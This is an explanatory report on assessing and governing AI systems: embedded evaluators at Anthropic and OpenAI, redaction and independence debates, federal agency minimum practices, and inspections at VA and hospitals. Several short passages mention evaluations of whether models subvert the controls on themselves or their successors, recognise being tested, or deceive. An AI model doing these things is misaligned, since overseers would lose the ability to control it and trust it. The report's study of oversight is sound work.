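The assessor begins with a matrix that shows who should be responsible for what at each stage, from the initial idea to monitoring. The assessor then uses an interview protocol with questions for each group, including leaders, developers, end users and the people the system affects. The assessor uses the answers, data and test results to rate the system against a table of good practice, then writes a standard report with findings and recommendations.

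Interviewing several groups separately seems the most useful part. At the bank, the head of customer service might say that reviewers read every conversation before approving a large refund, while the reviewers might say they have thirty seconds per case. A certifier who saw only the written procedure could miss that contradiction, and an impact ratio would not show it.

Kim and colleagues tested the prototype on a tool that tags business documents at a large private company and on one that allocates housing assistance at a public agency. They also interviewed six people with experience in AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the framework is sound, usable in different organisations, and able to find problems specific to a system. The tests also showed that assessors need flexibility in applying it, and that the timing of an assessment matters.

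This evidence is encouraging but limited. The researchers applied their own framework to two systems, so it is unclear whether other assessors would find the same problems. Six experts can judge whether a method looks usable, but they can hardly judge whether it works better than an ordinary audit. Kim and colleagues call for larger and longer studies, and do not claim to show that a better process causes better outcomes. That link is an assumption behind both their framework and ISO/IEC 42001.

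### Why assessors want to work inside AI developers

The bank's auditors cannot examine the laboratory whose model the refund agent runs on. Outside evaluators have mostly tested such models shortly before release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A laboratory may use a model internally long before selling it, and the danger in that period depends partly on the company's monitors and procedures, which evaluators cannot test by sending questions to the model. Testing is also harder when a model recognises that it is being tested.

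Embedded assessors work inside the company for weeks or months. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends that they cover at least the monitoring, security controls and permissions of internal agents, and the alignment of models (whether the models pursue the goals their developers intend). It also recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate concerns.

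No law yet requires this much access, although the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for independent outside evaluations in many cases. The current arrangements depend on promises the companies made in autumn 2026. In one of these, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

### Anthropic and METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access". It also works with SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally.

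Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

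On 14 October, the day before the announcement, METR published its own proposal setting out its approach to risk assessment. METR wants the right to disclose whether a company has used its redaction rights and whether any finding depends heavily on what the company removed. Readers would then know how much of the argument is missing.

The first large result, on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, appeared on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its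 earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

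For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader category than those it had announced three weeks earlier. This may be because the work began in August, before the announcement. The next report should show which terms apply in practice.

METR's access has grown over the year, and so have the redactions in its reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), dated 20 October, relied only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but removed nothing. When assessors see little secret material, their reviews contain little to redact. Deeper access probably made METR's conclusions better informed, but readers had to take more of them on trust.

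### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-level access for outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four organisations, whose tasks differ considerably.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). They are examining whether the company's models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR test its monitoring again.

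Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, which studies the internal computations of models, mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

The terms are easiest to compare side by side. The Anthropic column gives the terms announced in October.

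| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Independence | No payment for the work published in November | OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods | No payment, but OpenAI approves the staff |
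| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | No veto | Two reports, with limits on what staff say in conversation | Editorial control, but nothing on models used only internally |

The limit on conversations is unusual. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way, such as from the monitor's records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from misunderstandings in informal conversation, but it also gives the company some influence over whether Apollo can publish the least documented facts, which may be the most important.

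Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the restrictions most openly. The six-week pilot begins in early December. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Disputes can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete, unredacted findings.

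The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious gap, because those models are often the most capable and the incidents that led to the pledges happened during internal testing. But a deployer such as the bank can rent only released models, so the published results may be the ones it needs.

Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors, since nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but sees the terms as a retreat from the pledge. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027 but have not yet agreed on the details.

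### Whether audits can come before criteria

Critics say AI auditors lack agreed criteria, sufficient access and real independence. If they are right, calling the work an "audit" may reassure people more than it should.

Some evaluators accept part of this. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI. There are no settled methods for measuring that risk, she argues, and companies' safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She wants assessors to work more like scientists, who form hypotheses about what could go wrong, look for evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Companies and outside researchers could then use that evidence to work out standards.

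Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims, as auditors do in other industries. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI follows this design and will assess four claims, including that strong evaluations do not elicit subversion.

That claim illustrates Cotra's worry, since any result depends on what counts as a strong evaluation. But asking for claims also pushes a company to be precise. "Our monitor catches dangerous actions" is too vague for a test to disprove, so the company would need to claim something like "our monitor catches at least 95% of planted attempts to copy customer data". The two approaches probably suit different stages. Open-ended investigation can come first, to find the questions worth asking, and a company can later turn the answers into claims for someone to check every year.

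There is some evidence that an audit can be useful before anyone has agreed on criteria. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of a section of Anthropic's risk report on the automation of research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found that the evidence in the report did not establish this. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that had too few respondents and answer options that were too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR found these faults without an official standard. It recommended larger samples and more detailed answer options, which might serve as a rough starting point for a criterion for such surveys.

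By November, METR was also testing a threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such disagreements help show where a threshold is ambiguous.

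Accountants likewise audited American companies for decades before their profession began to codify common principles in the 1930s. This gives some support to the reply that early audits produce the criteria, but that reply depends on other people being able to read the evidence. If Anthropic removes most of what METR found informative, other laboratories cannot copy the good practices and outside scientists cannot dispute METR's judgement.

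Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit, because details of how a company speeds up its research could help competitors do the same. It is much weaker for a monitor's miss rate or the design of a permission system. Companies could agree to publish this information while keeping their training methods secret.

Publishing more would not settle whether assessors are independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw.

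A resident examiner at the refund agent's bank works for a government agency, and the bank cannot end the arrangement. METR has no such legal backing, although Anthropic itself has drawn the comparison with bank supervision. Despite its ties to Anthropic, METR has published conclusions that were awkward for the company, including the one about the inadequate evidence. But an outsider cannot know which criticisms an assessor softened or never made.

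A law could give assessors a right of access, let them report serious concerns to a public authority and stop a developer from dismissing them for an unwelcome finding. Experience with Local Law 144 suggests that such a law would need an enforcement agency with enough staff and information to check compliance. The authority would also have to decide what a satisfactory assessment looks like, which would require the kind of detailed, published evidence that the voluntary assessments have only begun to produce.

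## How organisations manage where guidance is missing

Most organisations have no detailed standard to follow, and few will ever have assessors like METR in their offices. The bank with the refund agent has had to set its own sample sizes, alarm limits and retention periods. Many organisations instead rely on existing arrangements, such as a security team, a committee or a supplier, and some stop checking a system once it is running.

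Much of the public evidence comes from federal agencies and hospitals in the United States. The agencies must publish inventories of their AI and answer to auditors, and a government office surveys hospitals about their AI.

### Five strategies and what they cost

An organisation can extend a regime it already runs, as banks did with model risk management. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, who thinks the government no longer has the resources for human review. He would rely largely on information security, letting agents run alone only with minimal privileges, well-analysed networks and continuous monitoring. This needs few new staff, but security monitoring is designed to find intruders. An agent with valid credentials could approve the wrong farm payment without causing any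 unusual network traffic.

A central review committee brings together lawyers, security staff and subject experts, but its main drawback is delay. If a bank has 300 AI systems and its committee reviews ten a month, the first round takes two and a half years. By then, vendors will have released several updates to the systems it reviewed first. The committee mostly decides whether a system can go into use, so somebody else has to monitor it afterwards.

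Relying on a vendor's tools and contract is cheaper, and the vendor knows the product. But American Banker's opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* points out that a contract may protect a bank's data while leaving open how staff use the technology. Buyers are still learning what to ask for. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), from Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), recommends that federal agencies collect and apply lessons from earlier purchases. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government's central purchasing agency has issued a policy for AI contracts that can be used immediately, ahead of formal rules.

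Some organisations restrict or delay the use of AI. The National Nuclear Security Administration allows only specific models, so that staff can trust the output, and the Library of Congress tries out ideas in a sandbox but receives more proposals than it can support. Staff go without the benefits of the tools they have to wait for, and some will use a public chatbot in the meantime.

The last strategy is to carry on without formal monitoring and trust each user to check the output. This requires almost no resources until something goes wrong. American Banker describes an employee who deploys the approved tool and moves on, "assuming the hard governance work was done".

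### What surveys show

Many of the figures for companies in general come from firms that sell governance software or advice, and these firms often survey their own customers or contacts. Official surveys cover fewer sectors but are more reliable.

The largest survey discussed here covers US hospitals. ASTP, the health department's technology policy office, reports in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025) that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, most commonly to estimate how an inpatient's health will develop. TechTarget's *Hospital adoption of EHR integrated predictive AI spikes* and HIT Consultant report further figures from the survey. The Defense Department figures in the table come from a GAO survey described in EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

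| Practice | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated models for accuracy | US hospitals, 2024 | 82% |
| Evaluated models for bias | US hospitals, 2024 | 74% |
| Carried out evaluation or monitoring after launch | US hospitals, 2024 | 79% |
| Made a committee or task force accountable for evaluation | US hospitals, 2024 | 66% |
| Made division or department leaders accountable | US hospitals, 2024 | 60% |
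| Had set up, or begun to set up, oversight bodies | Ten parts of the Defense Department, mid-2025 | 9 of 10 |
| Expected continuous monitoring of one chosen system's outputs | Ten parts of the Defense Department, mid-2025 | 7 of 10; the other 3 did not know |

The 79% may overstate how thoroughly hospitals check their models. "Evaluation or monitoring" could include a hospital that checked one model once after launch, and ASTP adds that fewer hospitals evaluated or monitored all or most of their models. Hospitals also report on themselves, and those that check their models more may be more willing to answer.

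*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of hospital AI, reports that only 58.1% of hospitals monitored AI after launch in 2024, much lower than the 79% above. The two figures may largely agree, because if the 79% refers only to the 71% of hospitals that use predictive AI, it equals about 56% of all hospitals (0.79 × 0.71).

Nearly every respondent in GAO's ten Defense Department cases had started to set up an oversight body, but three could not say whether anyone would monitor the system. This suggests that setting up a committee is easier than arranging for someone to read the output every week, though GAO warned that its cases cannot represent the whole department.

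Reliable figures on incident plans are harder to find. The inspection of the Department of Veterans Affairs described below is more informative than most surveys because the inspectors searched the incident reports themselves.

### The minimum practices for federal agencies

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for AI in most federal agencies. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a 2025 memorandum with the number M-25-21, the office tells agencies to adopt AI faster and to attach safeguards to *high-impact* uses. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, even if a person oversees them.

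Each agency must appoint a chief AI officer and update its inventory at least once a year. For high-impact uses it must also follow seven minimum practices.

| Practice | What the agency must do | What it has to decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before launch | Test for realistic results, if necessary by querying a vendor's service from outside | How many tests, and what result is good enough |
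| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data, likely effects and costs; have an uninvolved colleague review it and an official sign for the risk | How often to update it |
| Ongoing monitoring | Look for harm, and for changes in the system, its data or its use | Frequency, metrics and thresholds |
| Training | Train and assess the people who operate the system | Content and interval |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable | How many cases one person can review |
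| Appeals | Offer people a timely human review, where appropriate | What counts as timely |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate | How much weight to give the comments |

The practices are more concrete than much of the guidance for banks, and the independent reviewer is a useful addition. But the right-hand column contains most of what the refund agent's bank also had to work out alone. The memorandum sets stricter requirements for approval than for monitoring. An official must sign for the risk and the chief AI officer must set up a monitoring process, but nobody has to sign for the monthly checks.

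Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document the practices. They must safely stop any high-impact use that does not comply.

Agencies can forgo the required practices in two ways. Pilots are exempt if they are small and short, the chief AI officer certifies them, and the agency applies the practices where it can. The chief AI officer may also waive a practice for a particular system after deciding in writing that following it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days, and generally publish a summary.

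### What happened at the deadline

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* is based on questions to 28 agencies and on their published inventories.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labor | One high-impact use, with all practices in place |
| Veterans Affairs | Compliance fields filled in for 90 deployed high-impact uses; four others retired or moved back to pre-deployment |
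| NASA | One high-impact use, with monitoring protocols and independent review unfinished |
| State | One high-impact use retired; no information on appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | One system reclassified; its one deployed high-impact use not yet compliant |
| Energy | Two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant reclassified as not high-impact |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health, Justice, Homeland Security | No updated inventory and no reply |

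The deadline had some effect, since agencies withdrew several systems, but it did not work as written everywhere. The Environmental Protection Agency's deployed system still did not meet the memorandum's requirements after 3 April, so on a plain reading the agency should have switched it off. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, although its own inventory listed two of them as unfinished.

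Agencies have a reason to reclassify systems, because reclassifying a system is much less work than monitoring it. Some of the changes were probably right, since an assistant that drafts routine emails is not a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. But the same general-purpose assistant can draft an email in one office and a medical record in another.

Agencies rarely used waivers. The Department of Energy had one for a document search tool, which should not have needed it because the department classed the tool as not high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that waivers could become more common.

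Homeland Security has since made waivers easier to grant. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reports that the department's chief AI officer may waive any requirement of a directive in force since September, including its bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, objects that no privacy or civil rights office reviews these waivers and that they have no expiry date. The waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's yearly recertification should still apply when the officer waives one of the seven practices. It would not apply to the waiver of a ban that exists only in the department's directive.

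What counts as "high-impact" is also changing. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that in August the US government's personnel agency advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside this category, which requires more scrutiny. The EU AI Act, by contrast, lists hiring among its high-risk areas.

### What GAO found behind the inventories

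The memorandum's safeguards depend on an agency knowing what AI it has. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March report on the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), shows that this can be difficult. The IRS's internal inventory grew from 10 AI uses in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025, but it left out several AI-enabled tools that contractors supplied to help build criminal cases. More than a quarter of the entries did not explain how the use would benefit the agency.

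Systems also entered the inventory late. Work began in November 2022 on a tool that looks for possible insider threats among users of IRS systems, but the tool did not appear in the inventory until June 2025. The public sees even less, because agencies may withhold sensitive uses and some research. In December 2024 the IRS published 49 uses, while its internal inventory had 107.

GAO also found that the Small Business Administration did not publish its first inventory until March 2026, although such requirements have been in development since 2020. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* adds that agencies compile the inventories themselves and that some offices are unsure what to report. The number of high-impact uses an agency reports therefore depends partly on how carefully it looked for them.

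### Chat tools at the Department of Veterans Affairs

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) filled in every compliance field for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. Its Office of Inspector General (OIG) was meanwhile reviewing two tools outside that group, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which are general-purpose assistants that VA staff may use with patient information. The OIG first warned of a possible risk to patients in January, in *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and published its full findings in June, in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026).

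VA had no way to measure how much clinicians used the tools. As a sample, the inspectors read 135 prompts that staff had shared with one another. Of these, 79 were clinical, and 56 of the 79 produced clinical notes. VA had classed another product, Ambient AI Scribe, as high-impact because it listens to a visit and drafts the note. A clinician who pastes a transcript into VA GPT gets much the same result without any of the required safeguards.

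VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools with search engines and stressed that each user is responsible for the output. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine links to existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text.

Responsibility is harder to settle. The inspectors used Copilot Chat to go through interviews and documents, and judged that this use was not high-impact because AI was not the principal basis for their decisions. A doctor who edits an AI-written note could make the same argument. The inspectors' case is stronger, though, because OMB's definition can apply even when a person oversees the result, and the next doctor to treat the patient may rely on the note without knowing that AI wrote it.

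The inspectors cite a study of AI-written clinical notes in which 1.5% of the output was invented, and 44% of those inventions could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. If these rates apply to each sentence independently, a 30-sentence note has about an 18% chance of containing at least one serious invention before the clinician edits it.

VA could not identify such errors through its existing safety procedures. Staff report mistakes and near misses through a system that receives about 180,000 submissions a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none. If AI had contributed to even one report in 10,000, there should have been about 18 a year. The tools may have caused no harm. But the form had no category for AI, so a safety manager would probably have filed a wrong dose under medication errors even if AI had contributed to it, and VA could not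 identify which records AI had written.

The patient safety centre had asked for an AI category in 2025, but nobody had formally decided on the request. After the January warning, VA gave the centre a seat on an AI committee, and the centre planned to add the category and train staff to report AI-related events. VA aims to finish responding to the three recommendations by April 2027. Extending an existing regime can work, but someone has to change its forms and categories first.

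### Who monitors AI in hospitals

Most hospitals did not build the models they use. In a 2023 survey, 79% of hospitals with predictive models had some from the supplier of their electronic health records, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025). MedTech Dive reports that 61% of the hospitals using predictive models had evaluated them. (The 82% in the 2024 survey may reflect different wording as well as real progress.)

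Hospitals were more likely to evaluate models on their own data if they had developed their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger group. Patients need roughly the reverse, because a hospital that buys a model knows less about it than one that built it, and a small rural hospital may differ most from the places where the vendor tested it.

Local figures can show variation that an average hides. The review that gave the 58.1% figure describes a voice-based system for monitoring patients that completed 94% of its questions about daily activities but under 10% of those about treatments. In another case, a model for diagnosing COVID-19 had an AUC of about 0.70 over 19 weeks, but the figure ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 in different parts of that period. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. A hospital that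 saw the AUC fall to 0.66 would have to decide whether to switch the model off, retrain it or wait.

Guidance from the sector does not answer that. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published seven elements of responsible use. VA OIG summarises them as governance structures, privacy and transparency, data security, ongoing quality monitoring, voluntary and blinded reporting of safety events, risk and bias assessment, and staff education. Separate federal guides call for testing and monitoring with local data, and for experts such as data scientists on oversight committees.

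The reporting element probably adds the most, because a hospital that followed it would have the reporting channel that VA lacked. The other elements set out what a hospital should have in place, as OMB's seven practices do for agencies. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, argues that researchers now need to find out how to monitor, including which metrics should trigger action.

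### Why monitoring lapses

Auditors and inspectors interview officials about what went wrong, so their reports also offer explanations for why oversight stops. Participants in NIST's workshops mostly described technical obstacles, such as missing baselines, while federal officials more often describe organisational ones.

Some agencies have lost staff or left posts unfilled. One IRS research unit lost 63 employees who had worked full- or part-time on AI, and the agency had no plan to replace their skills. At the Small Business Administration, officials could not establish why earlier inventories had gone unpublished, because the responsible staff had changed and the documentation was missing. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October report on the Defense Department, the department's Responsible AI Division, whose tasks include testing and monitoring, had filled three of its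 ten posts by February 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) gives the same count. Officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation.

The Defense Department's council on responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, partly because its members were busy with a toolkit for generative AI. The council had no charter setting how often it should meet. Officials from four parts of the department said that collaboration could have helped with problems they had during the pause.

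Responsibility is often spread too widely. At VA, two teams that coordinated AI for health care had no formal relationship, and the patient safety centre's lead for AI reported a single meeting with the digital health office. Three-quarters of hospitals told ASTP that several bodies were accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Those bodies may each review it carefully, or each may expect another to notice a problem.

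Leaders' priorities also affect how organisations manage risk. A VA leader told inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". For a chat tool, this leaves risk management to individual clinicians, who have patients waiting.

The evidence on cost is weaker. The hospital researchers suggested that some hospitals skip evaluation because of cost, limited technical capacity, a lack of financial incentive, or a belief that nobody requires it. These explanations are plausible, but the hospitals did not give them themselves.

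Jönsson and colleagues want business owners, subject experts and legal officers to share responsibility for a running system with its engineers. But they suggest defining roles for AI operations at the third of five maturity levels, after the organisation has begun releasing systems. That seems late, because the first systems would run without a settled owner and habits from that period tend to last.

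### Which strategies have caught failures

Local monitoring has the most direct support. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, a review of the work that follows when hospitals adopt AI for their operations, found that monitoring took resources but detected declines in performance that staff could correct. The review covers 12 groups of cases, chosen because they dealt with such burdens, so it cannot show how often monitoring succeeds. It also could not reliably estimate the cost of the work. One controlled German study found no significant increase in the burden of review. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, another review, likewise concludes that direct evidence on monitoring live clinical systems is limited.

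Outside inspections have found failures in how agencies manage AI. GAO found tools missing from the IRS inventory, and VA's inspectors found a whole class of clinical use without safeguards, but neither was checking whether particular outputs were wrong.

For the other strategies the evidence is thinner:

| Strategy | Evidence that it detects or prevents failures |
|---|---|
| Extending an existing regime | Mixed. VA's safety reports contained no mention of AI until inspectors intervened |
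| Central committee | Mostly descriptions of how committees work; the Defense Department's stopped meeting for months |
| Vendor's tools and contracts | Advice on what to ask for, but no measured effect on failures |
| Restricting or delaying use | A withdrawn system can do no more harm, but nobody has measured what staff use in its place |
| No formal monitoring | None. Failures come to light only if a user or an outsider notices them |

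Committees and contracts may work despite the lack of evidence for them. When a committee talks a department out of a bad purchase, the failure it prevents goes unrecorded, and a contract can give the buyer the data access needed for local monitoring. But an organisation with one extra employee to assign has better grounds for having that person check outputs than for putting them on the committee.

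A hospital group could test this at modest cost. It could start regular monitoring at half of its sites and leave the rest with their existing committees. Every site would run a copy of the model, with the same known faults, on past patient records. After six months the group could compare how many of the faults each half had noticed, how long that took and how many hours staff had spent.
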